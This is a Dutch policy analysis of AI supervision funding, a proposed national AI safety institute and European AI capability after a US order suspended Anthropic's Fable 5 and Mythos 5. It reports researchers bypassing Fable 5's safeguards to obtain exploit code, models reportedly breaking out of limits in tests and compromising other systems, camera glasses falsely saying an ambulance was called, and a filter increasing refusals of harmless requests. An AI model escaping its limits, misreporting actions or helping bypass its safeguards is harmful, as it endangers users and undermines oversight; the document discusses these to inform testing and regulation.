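The AP relied on other people's work for most of this. It took the test scores and hallucination rates from public websites, and it cited scenarios from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, for the effects of AI on national security. This approach is sensible for a broad overview, but it does not require the AP to measure what a frontier model can do.

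### Budgets, staff and missing figures

The government is cutting the AP's 2027 budget by €3.1 million, to €56.8 million. This is a smaller cut than it had planned a year earlier, but Monterie reports that the budget will fall to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP estimates that it needs €100 million for all its work, but the cost of AI supervision cannot be derived from that figure.

The AP already struggles to deal with complaints on time, and demand for its existing work is growing. In 2025 it registered more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy violations, with complaints up 75% from 2024, according to Dutch IT Channel's *AP ontvangt fors meer privacyklachten*. It also received 39,407 data breach reports.

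Sandra Molenaar, director of the Consumentenbond, called the cuts incomprehensible and argued that the rise of AI requires a stronger regulator. Digital rights groups also worry about the AP's new chair, Geert Potjewijd, who used to defend companies such as Meta, TikTok and Uber as a lawyer. Bits of Freedom thinks this damages the AP's credibility, while others see it as useful expertise. Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International urged him in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de AP* (2026) to make sure that the AP stands firmly behind citizens.

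The best evidence on the cost of the new tasks should come from the regulators' feasibility assessments of the bill. When the AP assessed the Dutch law implementing the EU's Digital Services Act in 2023, it set out how the law would affect its staff and budget (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). A similar assessment of the AI bill would let parliament compare what the AP needs with what the cabinet offers.

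The AFM has made public its assessment, *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), which it sent on 11 June in reply to the finance minister's request of 28 April 2026. But the AFM would supervise only part of the financial sector's AI, so its needs are a poor guide to the total.

The assessments by the AP and the RDI do not appear to be public, and neither regulator appears to publish how many of its staff work on AI or how many more it would need. PRO has asked when the cabinet will share the results of the assessments. Until the cabinet does, outsiders can see that the AP's overall budget is shrinking, but not how large the shortfall for AI is.

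### The RDI's preparation

The RDI started preparing before the AI Act became law. It asked the European Commission for help designing a national supervision system, and the Commission set up a project with UNESCO. The EU paid for the project through its Technical Support Instrument, a programme that helps member states carry out reforms.

According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission supports the Netherlands in setting up national Artificial Intelligence supervision system*, the project was to review existing supervision systems, collect good practices and work out scenarios. It would also give the RDI practical help and involve authorities from other EU countries. This could save the RDI from designing everything itself, but a temporary advisory project cannot replace permanent inspectors.

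The RDI has built some technical capacity. In a 2024 position paper, it reported that its AI Safety & Security lab was operational and that it already assessed AI risks in its regular supervision. It had also published guidance with the NCSC, the government's cybersecurity centre, on the secure use of systems built on general-purpose AI, and it chaired a working group of more than 20 regulators that shared knowledge and prepared advice on the Act. For frontier AI, the number of people in the lab and the models they can test would matter more than the fact that the lab exists.

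In their joint final advice of November 2024, *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (RDI, 2024), the AP and the RDI said that regulators should prepare while the government was still writing the law, and should receive the money they needed to do so, because the AI Act was already in force and had fixed deadlines.

In their 2026 reaction to the bill, the two regulators said supervisory capacity would keep growing and the AP would take on significantly more tasks (Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*).

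### The cabinet's answer on money

The cabinet's April letter did not promise extra money. The cabinet was still working out the costs and kept open the option of reprioritising within existing budgets, without showing that this would be enough.

Reprioritising might cover part of the work. The AP already investigates algorithms under privacy law, and the RDI already looks at AI in its regular inspections. The rules for most high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so the regulators do not need all their inspectors at once. The draft bill would also let them charge companies for some of the costs.

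But the AP would have to find these people while its budget falls and complaints rise. The draft bill separates the AP's AI staff from the rest, so an inspector who moves to AI supervision can no longer work on privacy cases. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer, PRO called it unrealistic to expect the new tasks not to raise costs. D66 asked whether the cabinet agreed that existing supervision should not suffer. JA21 added that AI specialists are scarce, which means money alone will not fill the posts quickly.

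The demands for more money and more speed can also conflict, because the bill cannot go to the House until the cabinet has covered its costs. If the regulators hold out for extra funds, the law may arrive later. If they accept reprioritisation, they may get their powers sooner but have too few people to use them. Publishing the AP's and RDI's assessments would at least show how large this problem is.

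### Does this work build expertise on frontier models?

Before the 2025 House elections, the AP tested the voting advice of four well-known chatbots. It created profiles that matched the positions of different parties, using statements from two established voting aids, which compare a voter's opinions with those of the parties. It then asked the chatbots to name the best three parties for each profile and checked whether their advice fitted the profile.

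The chatbots usually recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to left-wing, progressive profiles and the PVV to right-wing, conservative ones. They almost never recommended parties in the centre, even to profiles based on those parties' own positions. The AP concluded that chatbots were unsuitable for voting advice and that providers' measures to prevent such advice often did not work.

Some of the skills behind this test are useful for frontier AI, and people who are good at them would be valuable in any organisation that tests models. The AP had to choose a task with a known answer, ask several models the same kind of question and look for a pattern in the errors. It also checked for itself whether companies' safeguards worked.

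However, the AP tested what the chatbots would tell an ordinary voter. A test for dangerous capabilities has to measure how much a model could help someone who tries hard to misuse it. That can require fuller access to the model and colleagues who know how to break into a network or handle a pathogen, neither of which the voting test required. The test also could not show what caused the bias, because the chatbots and their underlying models were not transparent.

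A more recent AP study, published in November 2026, came closer to product safety. It covered six pairs of AI camera glasses, two of which the AP tested extensively in simulated situations. When a tester asked for help with resuscitation, one pair repeatedly responded that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. The AP also found security flaws that could let someone nearby watch recordings or operate the camera (Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*).

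Finding such flaws takes technical skill, some of which would be useful in cybersecurity work on frontier models. But the AP wanted to know whether the product was safe for consumers. In another scenario, one pair of glasses gave dating advice to a tester who claimed to be interested in a minor. A spokesperson explained in Nieuws.nl's *Camerabril kan gevaarlijk zijn, waarschuwt privacywaakhond AP* that the testers stopped once they had seen enough to show the problem. That was sufficient for a consumer warning, but a team measuring a dangerous capability would normally have to find out how far the model would go.

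The law also limits what the AP can do. After the voting test, it could warn voters and call on providers to improve their safeguards, and its findings could help the AI Office. But even with the bill's new powers, the AP could not order changes under the Act to a chatbot whose provider also developed the model.

Civil society groups can sometimes go to court when Dutch regulators lack the power to act. Under the Digital Services Act, neither the AP nor the ACM could act against Meta over its recommendation algorithms, because the powers lay with the Irish regulator and the Commission. Bits of Freedom took Meta to a Dutch court instead. The judge ordered Meta to make it easy to find a timeline without profiling and to remember the user's choice, or pay a penalty of up to €5 million. This worked because the regulation gave users a clear right that a court could enforce. Litigation is less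 suited to finding out whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Funding supervision would therefore build some of the expertise that frontier AI requires, mainly in testing how systems behave in use. It would build more if the cabinet set aside part of the money for technical staff and shared test facilities, for example around the RDI's lab. The AP has called for investment in test facilities to deal with systemic risks. If the money goes only to handling complaints and checking companies' documents, supervision of debt collectors and employers will improve, but the Netherlands will learn little about what the next frontier model can do.

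## The case for a Dutch AI safety institute

Advocates of a Dutch AI safety institute want the state to find out for itself whether a frontier model can help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Such institutes are not normally regulators, so the ten national authorities and the AI Office would still handle fines and bans.

A Dutch AI safety institute has support in both the coalition and the opposition. MPs from D66, the party of prime minister Jetten, asked for one in written questions of 17 June 2026. Laurens Dassen, leader of the opposition party Volt, also proposed one, preferably together with France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Jetten responded positively on 17 September, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). The cabinet as a whole has not expressed support.

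### From dependence to testing

D66 sent its questions days after Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of an American export order. The party argued that the Dutch economy and vital sectors, such as energy and payments, depend on frontier models, and that no Dutch body can test them independently. The British institute can test such models because it has access agreements with companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. D66 asked the cabinet to set up a Dutch institute with the same task and suitable powers.

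In her reply of 31 August (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026), Aerdts agreed that the country depends on American providers for the most advanced AI, and she did not dispute that it lacks its own capacity to test their models. The claim that vital sectors depend on these models is plausible, but neither she nor D66 gave figures for how many power companies, hospitals or banks run essential processes on a frontier model.

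The Cyberbeveiligingswet, a cybersecurity law in force since 15 August 2026, requires operators to assess the risks to their own systems, take account of weaknesses at their direct suppliers and have a continuity plan. Aerdts wrote that it is not up to the government to draw up exit strategies for operators in case a model disappears.

This makes the case for an institute stronger than the one D66 presented. A water company can ask a supplier for documents, but it can hardly test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. If a hundred operators use the same model, each has to trust the developer or pay for its own tests. A public institute could test the model once and share the results with all of them.

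Vital sectors are also exposed to models they do not use, because an attacker can use a model against a company that has no AI. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, Aerdts (2026) thought it likely that someone would eventually use a model like Mythos against Dutch interests. She added that nobody could establish the real impact of such models because public technical details were still lacking. This is the best evidence that the Netherlands needs its own testers. A government with a capable team and access to the model would not have had to wait for the developer to publish more.

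However, Aerdts also suspected that the gap between frontier models and less advanced ones was smaller than the news coverage suggested. In August she added that a model's capabilities depend heavily on its "harness", the software that supplies it with tools and instructions. She also cited independent research in which other models could also find software vulnerabilities, so access to a frontier model was often unnecessary. If this is right, an institute that examined only the newest closed models would miss much of the danger.

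But this is more a reason to widen the tests than to do without them. Finding a vulnerability is only one part of an attack, and the cabinet had to rely on other people's research even for that. An institute could have an open and a closed model attack the same network with the same harness, and measure how much further the closed one gets.

A harder problem, which the D66 questions do not address, is what the government would do with the answer. The cabinet's main advice to organisations is to take basic security measures continuously and on time, and that advice holds whatever the next model can do. A test is worth running only if the result can change a decision, for example by prompting the NCSC to send an urgent warning or a ministry to keep a model away from its confidential files.

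Legal powers are a related gap. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï* (2026), Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals asked which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop a threat that comes from an AI system's own behaviour. He referred to incidents in which OpenAI's models broke out of their limits during internal security tests and compromised other organisations' systems. An institute could help detect and investigate such a threat, but another body would need the authority to stop it.

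### The British AI Security Institute

The UK institute is the cabinet's main example. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry published by the Clingendael institute, compares it with arrangements in France, Singapore and Denmark. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and focuses on emerging risks, including the risk that people cannot keep advanced AI under control or make it act reliably as they intend.

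In a typical capability test, testers give a model a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a deliberately insecure program, and score how often it succeeds. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a platform for testing specific capabilities of models, which companies, academics and other governments can also use. The Netherlands could therefore start with this software, but it would still need people who can design good tasks and tell whether a model failed because of a real limit or because the test was badly designed.

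The British government paid for a serious start. In 2023 it put an initial £100 million into the taskforce from which the institute grew.

The UK institute's access to models is less secure than its funding. The UK has no AI-specific legislation, according to Heijmans and colleagues, and a bill to create an AI authority has stalled. The institute therefore works with models that companies agree to share, and what it can learn depends on the version it gets. Testers can use the public version to find out how well a model's safeguards work, and a version without safeguards to find out what the model could do for someone who got round them. Early access also helps, because a developer can fix a problem more easily if it hears about it weeks before release than on the day itself.

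At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Heijmans and colleagues think it may have wanted to avoid the impression that the institute judges ethical matters such as freedom of expression, which could have irritated the United States. They infer this from the timing, so it is not firmly established. Still, a Dutch institute, like any other that needs the cooperation of American companies, would have reason to pay attention to the US government's views.

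### France, Singapore and Denmark

France chose a lighter form in February 2025, when it created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without setting up a new legal body. INESIA mainly coordinates work at existing organisations, including the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute and the national measurement laboratory. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and security runs it together with a directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA also does research, both on its own and with foreign safety institutes, including on how to test AI agents.

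The Netherlands could copy this arrangement fairly quickly, because the arrangement would not need a founding law. It could, for example, link the NCSC, the RDI's lab and a few research groups. But the partners would keep their own staff and priorities, so nobody may have time to test a new model that comes out while the NCSC is busy with an attack.

Singapore has a dedicated AI safety institute, and Heijmans and colleagues consider the country's approach a compelling model for similar states. Singapore has limited resources and has focused on tools and standards that others can use. Its AI Verify Foundation maintains open-source software for checking AI systems, including a kit for "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its makers can fix it. Singapore also hosted a conference in 2025 that produced an international list of priorities for safety research.

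A Dutch institute of this kind would help the AP and the other regulators examine AI systems. It would also give the Netherlands something to offer foreign institutes. But ministers would need more than a testing kit to learn what an unreleased model can do.

Denmark's legal position is closest to that of the Netherlands, since both are small EU countries under the AI Act, but its national centre for AI in society, CAISA, does different work. CAISA opened in May 2025. It makes academic research accessible to the public, gives advice, and has published a report on the stories people tell about artificial general intelligence. The Danish government set aside about €8.4 million for 2024–2027 to fund CAISA, a platform for Danish language models and the release of Danish text data. CAISA and the language models can also draw on another €5.4 million, so the centre must cost well under €14 million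 over those years. That is cheap, but the money pays for advice and public knowledge, and there is little sign of a laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities.

These examples give the Dutch cabinet options to choose from but little evidence of what works. Heijmans and colleagues think it is too early to evaluate most of the initiatives, and they advise the Netherlands to follow its own interests instead of copying another country. But they recommend that Dutch AI research concentrate on preventing risks in large language models and in models with both civilian and military uses, which is close to what a safety institute would do.

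### The interdepartmental study

Several ministries have been studying what form an independent Dutch institute might take. The cabinet first mentioned the study to the House in its answers to questions about Mythos. Aerdts said the study would probably produce an advisory report in September 2026, and the cabinet would then decide whether to set up an institute and what tasks and powers to give it. D66 had asked for a timetable before Budget Day, the third Tuesday of September, but Aerdts wanted to wait for the report before deciding anything.

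No decision on the institute is known as of 8 November 2026. The AI vision, presented two days earlier, left the question open, and Rijksoverheid's announcement of it contains no options, costs or date for a decision. IO+ named cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of the risks the institute would deal with.

TNO (2026), the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, has studied many of the same questions. Its study combines scenarios for AI safety with a review of the rise of safety institutes, a market consultation and an overview of Dutch initiatives, and ends with recommendations. It may have informed the cabinet's study, but neither Aerdts's August answers nor the November announcement mentions it.

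The clearest recent sign of funding came on 3 November, when ministers Heinen and Eerenberg of the finance ministry proposed extra spending on AI to meet Volt's wishes, starting at €3 million in 2027 and rising to €10 million a year from 2030. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* reported that it was unclear what the money was for and that the tax plan containing it did not yet have a majority, so it is too early to call this the institute's budget.

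If a specialist costs €150,000 a year including overheads, €3 million would pay for twenty people for a year, with nothing left for computing power. They could follow the field, test open models and join foreign exercises, but they could not examine every major release for cyber, biological and other risks. The €120 million announced with the AI vision is for a European project and does not solve this shortfall.

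### Other proposals for central expertise

Dutch politicians have discussed several other bodies with similar names. The oldest idea is an AI advisory council. In questions about the government's 2024 vision on generative AI (Tweede Kamer, 2024), one parliamentary group liked the idea of such a council as a centre of knowledge, but thought debates about values and ethics belonged in the House. The group also asked what powers the council would have.

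A year later, on 29 September 2025, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) revived the proposal for a council in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*. They argued that the government had a blind spot for AI and asked it to set up the council, whose independent experts would advise on opportunities and risks without waiting for a request.

In November 2025 more than fifty experts presented a National AI Delta Plan, which they had written at the request of Vincent Karremans, then caretaker minister of economic affairs. The plan proposed an AI Impact Institute to bring together research on the social, economic and security effects of AI, according to NL Times' *Dutch experts call for ambitious plan to dominate global artificial intelligence race* (2025). The institute was a small part of the plan, which would cost billions of euros a year and was mainly about growth, with more computing power,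 easier rules for start-ups and a city for testing self-driving cars.

In June 2026, Dassen asked for a council of ministers that could respond quickly to developments in AI. The cabinet declined because its ministerial taskforce on future prosperity and the business climate already covered digitalisation and AI. Aerdts wrote that a separate council would have similar aims. The aims do overlap on investment and competitiveness, but a taskforce with an economic brief is not an obvious place to decide how to respond to a model that makes cyberattacks easier.

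In the same answer, Aerdts told the House that the cabinet was reviewing how the government could best secure in-house technical knowledge of AI, and promised to inform the House when the review was finished. The review is the least ambitious of these plans, but it should come early, because without it the cabinet cannot know whether a new institute would fill a gap or take the few specialists that ministries already have.

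If a developer announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers, a safety institute would try to get access to the model and measure what it can do. The advisory council would tell the cabinet what the published results might mean, while the AI Impact Institute would study the effects on companies and society over a longer period. The ministerial council would decide on a response. Only the safety institute would produce new evidence about the model, so none of the other bodies could replace it. Even good test results would be of little use, however, if no group of ministers were ready to act on them.

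### Would it duplicate the AI Office?

A Dutch institute that checked whether frontier model developers complied with the AI Act would duplicate the Commission's work without having its powers.

But the Dutch government also has questions that a European supervisor has less reason to answer. Ministers may want to know whether a model can break into the kind of software that controls Dutch locks and pumps, or whether the intelligence services should change their estimate of a threat. An institute that worked on such questions would complement the AI Office, and could send it any findings that matter for enforcement.

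The risk of duplication is greater at home. The NCSC already follows AI models that people can use for cybersecurity, the AP publishes a half-yearly report on AI risks, and the RDI has its lab. Aerdts said the cabinet would take existing institutes and initiatives into account. The loose description in the November announcement, about spotting new risks in time, could fit any of these organisations. The institute would add little by publishing more general risk reports. Its distinctive job would be hands-on testing of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which none of the three appears to do.

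That could also be an argument for expanding the RDI's lab, which would be faster than founding a new body. But companies may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an inspectorate that can fine them for other products. A separate body without enforcement powers might win their trust more easily. D66's request for "suitable powers" could weaken this advantage, though the party did not specify which powers it meant.

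### Scarce staff

The Cyber Security Raad, an independent council of senior people from government, business and science that advises the cabinet, considers a lack of knowledge the biggest problem in defending the country against AI-driven attacks. Hostile actors, often states, have most of the expertise, and those who have it hardly share it, according to HCC's *AI als wapen bedreigt digitale veiligheid*. The council therefore wants the Netherlands and Europe to develop the knowledge themselves, partly through a competition for teams of researchers and companies.

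This is evidence both for and against a new institute, because the state needs more expertise but the institute would have trouble finding staff. If it recruited from the AP, the RDI and the NCSC, the government would gain no experts overall, and the supervision of AI in use could suffer just as the new rules take effect.

A few specialists spread over four organisations can do less than the same people in one team. Testing a model for cyber risks takes someone who can attack a network, someone who can build the test harness and someone who can judge the statistics. A regulator with two AI engineers will rarely have all three skills. Temporary postings from universities and regulators would let the institute form such a team without permanently taking staff from those organisations. Better pay would also help attract specialists, although the public sector cannot match what AI companies offer.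 The institute's possible size depends on the number of suitable researchers in the country.

### No guaranteed access to models

The most serious objection is that a Dutch institute might have only publicly available models to test. Companies have reasons to work with the UK because it started early, its institute has experience, and its government has signed broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and others about cooperation with industry, research and public services. The Netherlands is a smaller market and would start years later. A company that has already given the UK institute access to a model may see no benefit in a second round of tests in The Hague, and an American export order can cut off access even when the company is willing.

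D66 took the British access agreements as its model without explaining why companies would offer the Netherlands the same terms. The cabinet should find out whether they would before it decides on the institute's size. It could ask the main developers what they would share, how long before release, and whether the testers could publish their findings. If the developers offer weak terms, a British-style institute would be a poor investment.

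The institute could still do a good deal of useful work. Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and examine it without the developer's permission. By Aerdts's own account, open models come close to the most advanced ones, so testing them would show roughly what criminals could do with free software. The institute could also test the public versions of closed models as ministries and vital operators use them, connected to those organisations' own tools and data. If it did this work well, a developer might later agree to share more. However, none of these tests would give early warning of a capability found only in an unreleased closed model.

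### A joint European institute

Setting up the institute with France, the UK and Germany, as Dassen prefers, could ease the problems of staffing and access. The countries could pool their specialists, and developers would find it harder to ignore four governments than one. The Dutch would also benefit from British experience. The Cyber Security Raad also sees opportunities to build knowledge of AI-driven attacks with experts in Germany and France.

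Negotiations would take time, partly because the possible partners differ. The UK is outside the EU and has its own institute, while France's institute is a partnership of existing organisations with no separate legal form. The partners would have to agree on who pays, where the computers are located and which country is told first about a dangerous flaw. Security results are especially sensitive because a government that learns how a model breaks into a certain system can use that knowledge for defence or attack. EU partners might also ask why they should not strengthen the AI Office instead.

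Even with a joint institute, the Netherlands would need its own staff to contribute to the joint tests, understand the results and explain to a Dutch minister or grid operator what to do about them. The cabinet could therefore start with a small national team that tests open models with existing British software. If the negotiations succeed, that team could become the Dutch part of the joint institute. If they fail, it could still test open models and the products that Dutch ministries buy.

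## The case for building European and Dutch AI capability first

A safety institute would need specialists, computing power and developers willing to share their models. The fourth group in the Dutch debate, which includes AI entrepreneurs, researchers and MPs, expects the Netherlands to be short of all three until it builds more AI with its European partners. The strongest version of their argument is that a state with no models, computers or research teams within reach cannot judge a frontier model or bargain over access to it.

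### From economic dependence to weak oversight

Two reports from late 2025 made the economic case. The National AI Delta Plan warned that the country faced a "historic choice" and would become dependent on foreign technology unless it acted, according to Dutch News' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive*. In December, Peter Wennink, former chief executive of the chip-machine maker ASML, published a broader report on Dutch prosperity, in which AI was only one of the subjects. More than a thousand experts worked out its 51 investment proposals, which have a potential of €126 billion. The Rathenau Instituut, which studies how technology affects society, noted that the coalition agreement follows both reports on AI.

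Like the Delta Plan, Wennink's report is mainly about growth. The economic affairs ministry had linked AI capability to governance earlier that year, in a letter of April 2025 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025). It argued that developing advanced AI would help the Netherlands and Europe better understand American companies' large models, and would give them a fallback if access to those models became impossible or undesirable.

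The argument about understanding depends on people. *Input voor Rondetafelgesprek "Optimaal Benutten van AI-kansen"*, a paper for the House by Delta Plan co-author Blom, describes a small group of researchers as the core of the whole industry. These researchers increasingly move to San Francisco, London, Paris and Stockholm, where the leading laboratories are. Dutch researchers are spread over dozens of universities and groups, which are often too small to attract top people. If Blom is right, a Dutch regulator or institute that wants to hire someone who has trained a large model will mostly have to look abroad.

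The bargaining argument is that a customer who cannot go elsewhere has to accept the supplier's terms. In August 2025 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) set a goal that nobody should be able to use access to AI to put too much pressure on the Netherlands and the EU. It put the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 4–5%, compared with 74% for the United States. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $19 billion in Europe, including the UK. For 2025, Blom gives figures of more than $160 billion and about $20 billion.

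Michiel Bakker, who teaches AI at MIT and helped start the Delta Plan, put the risk more bluntly in NL Times. He said that if the Netherlands did nothing, all its companies would use American models "until Trump suddenly says we can't use them anymore". Seven months later, the US government did something close to that.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

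On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

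The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in getting its product back on the market, so its tests are not independent evidence. It also added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the model now refuses harmless requests more often.

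On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 was then still available only to the approved American group, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that it was unclear whether the EU would get access.

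In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions and that OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Switching to another American developer would therefore not have removed the risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the relationship between Anthropic and Washington a "fragile truce".

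### What the suspension cost the Netherlands

In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026) confirmed to the House that nobody had told the Dutch cabinet in advance about the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. She agreed that European users had lost access without any European say or right of appeal, and acknowledged that Europe had no alternative at their level.

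On 16 June, while the models were off, MPs Klos and Dassen (2026) responded with *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*. They proposed that the House ask the government to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for developing leading frontier models, naming computing power, research and talent. They argued that the availability of AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. The motion includes no budget and does not call for a Dutch model.

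The economic damage appears to have been small. Aerdts rated the direct effect on competitiveness as low because enough good models, including open ones, remained available. In June, she had also pointed out that American users lost access, so the shutdown had not significantly distorted competition. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities apart. If it learns to do so before a second order, only foreigners will lose access. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June already favoured American organisations, about a hundred by her count.

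The suspension is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut off every Dutch user of a model at once, but much weaker evidence that doing so would already cause serious harm. The harm would grow if ministries and companies built a model deeply into their work, or if the next order covered several developers. Outsiders cannot check how well the state has prepared for this because the cabinet does not publish its analyses of strategic dependencies, although the House can receive them in confidence.

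### The programmes and their money

In her answers, Aerdts referred mostly to programmes that had started or been planned before the suspension. The table combines these answers with the ministry's letters and Blom's paper.

| Programme | Money | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factory in Groningen | €202.6 million | Supercomputer and expertise centre | Procurement under way; full use expected in early 2028 |
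| GPT-NL | €13.5 million at the start | Open Dutch language model | In development in April 2025 |
| ELLIS institute | Blom asks for €10–15 million; nothing reserved | National AI research centre | Researchers and other initiators are working out the plan |
| Frontier AI initiative | Dutch share undecided in August 2026 | European developer of advanced AI | Conditional Dutch interest |
| AI gigafactory | No public money | Training and running frontier models | Cabinet leaves it to the market |
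| NADI, the agency for disruptive innovation | No amount announced by August 2026 | High-risk research | Not yet set up in August 2026 |
| National investment institution | €3–5 billion in capital | Investments closer to the market | Planned |

#### Groningen and the gigafactory

The Groningen AI factory is furthest along. In December 2025 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) said that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, would pay €71.7 million, six ministries €70.9 million and the region €60 million. The ministries of economic affairs and defence supply most of the ministries' share. Innovative smaller companies, researchers and public bodies will be able to use the factory's supercomputer before their products reach the market. The current national research supercomputer, Snellius, is unsuitable for developing very large models.

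The ministry could have bought capacity elsewhere or joined another country's AI factory, but it expected a machine in the Netherlands to do more for Dutch companies and research. Dialogic, the consultancy that compared the options, found that part of the added value lay in the country's image as a high-tech nation. In *Reken er maar (niet meer) op* (2025), the research council NWO and SURF, which runs Snellius, go further and ask for an extra €165 million a year for digital research infrastructure, more than twice the state's one-off contribution to Groningen.

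AI gigafactories would be far larger. The EU wants up to five of these mostly private data centres, and only consortia from countries that commit money in advance can compete for a place. The cabinet told the House in March 2026 that its budget had no room for such a commitment. After the suspension, D66 asked the cabinet to reconsider, but Aerdts still wanted the market to finance gigafactories entirely, as Wennink had recommended.

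This refusal is defensible. In its study for the ministry, the consultancy Ecorys found that one huge site is mainly useful for training the next generation of frontier models, which no Dutch company could yet do, and that several smaller sites are enough for running trained models. However, Ecorys expected Dutch demand for running models to grow strongly, and HCSS's *De strategische waarde van een AI Gigafabriek* (2026) considers much more digital infrastructure necessary to modernise the European economy.

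The already congested Dutch electricity grid is a further obstacle. In presentation notes on berthub.eu, software developer Bert Hubert doubts that ordering a few billion euros' worth of Nvidia chips would help Europe catch up if the power for them arrives only in 2030.

#### Models and research

GPT-NL is a small project by comparison. TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute started it in 2023 to make an open and transparent language model, and government guidance recommends open models to public bodies. It can help a ministry that wants to know where a model's training data came from, but it cannot replace Fable 5.

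The Frontier AI initiative is more ambitious. France and Germany are working with the Commission on a new public-private organisation that would develop advanced, competitive AI systems up to the commercial stage. In August 2026 the organisers were still looking for European partners, and the Netherlands was examining what it could contribute. If this is the European project to which the cabinet allocates €120 million in its AI vision, the Netherlands has done more than express conditional interest.

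ELLIS is a European network of AI researchers, with 42 units inside universities and a growing number of independent institutes. Blom wants a Dutch institute, preferably in Amsterdam, to bring scattered researchers together and produce new companies. He reports that businesses are willing to invest if the state puts in a similar amount. Wennink recommended the institute too, but the national budget has no money for it.

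Some supporters of a stronger Dutch AI sector do not want it to build frontier models. The state investment fund Invest-NL concluded that the Netherlands cannot compete with the United States and China on ever larger language models and does not need to. According to BOM's *The Netherlands must focus on next-gen and energy-efficient AI* (2025), the fund sees better chances in energy-efficient technology, good data and specialist knowledge. The ministry likewise accepted in 2025 that the country could not lead in every part of AI. Specialising may make economic sense, but a country that focuses on efficient chips or medical AI will not automatically learn how frontier models behave.

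#### Investment

The Delta Plan proposed NADI, modelled on Darpa, the American defence research agency that helped develop the internet. NADI would pay for research that is likely to fail but would matter greatly if it worked. The cabinet has adopted the idea but has not decided how to finance it. Aerdts conceded that requiring NADI to earn back all its money would be hard to combine with the risks it is supposed to take.

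The national investment institution would have to make a positive return, though a lower one than private investors demand, and reinvest the proceeds. It could help a Dutch AI company grow once the company has something to sell.

### Which programmes would help to evaluate models?

People who evaluate frontier models need to understand how developers train and adapt these models, and need a secure place to run them. Running a finished model thousands of times takes far less computing power than training it. A Dutch team testing open models would therefore not need a gigafactory, and a modest share of the Groningen machine could be enough for much of its work.

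Public bodies are among Groningen's intended users, and the expertise centre is meant to provide training and tools for testing AI. The ministry also named understanding advanced AI as one reason for the investment, but most of its justification concerns productivity, research and wider use of AI by smaller companies. A testing team would compete with these users for computing time unless the funders reserved some for it. Tests of cyberattack capabilities might also need stricter security than a shared research machine normally offers.

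GPT-NL has probably done more for AI evaluation than its budget suggests. Its developers have had to choose training data, decide how to measure progress and find out why a model was failing, which is useful experience for a tester. But their model is much weaker than frontier models, so they will not have met every problem that a tester of Fable 5 would.

Joining the Frontier AI initiative could teach Dutch researchers the most. They might see the training data, intermediate versions of the model and the model without its safeguards, all of which a developer can withhold from outside testers. The Dutch state would benefit only if some of them later worked for or advised it, which is far from certain when companies pay more. An ELLIS institute would be a cheaper way to keep experts available to the state. Blom's case for it is about talent and new companies, so the state would probably have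 to request and fund a model evaluation group.

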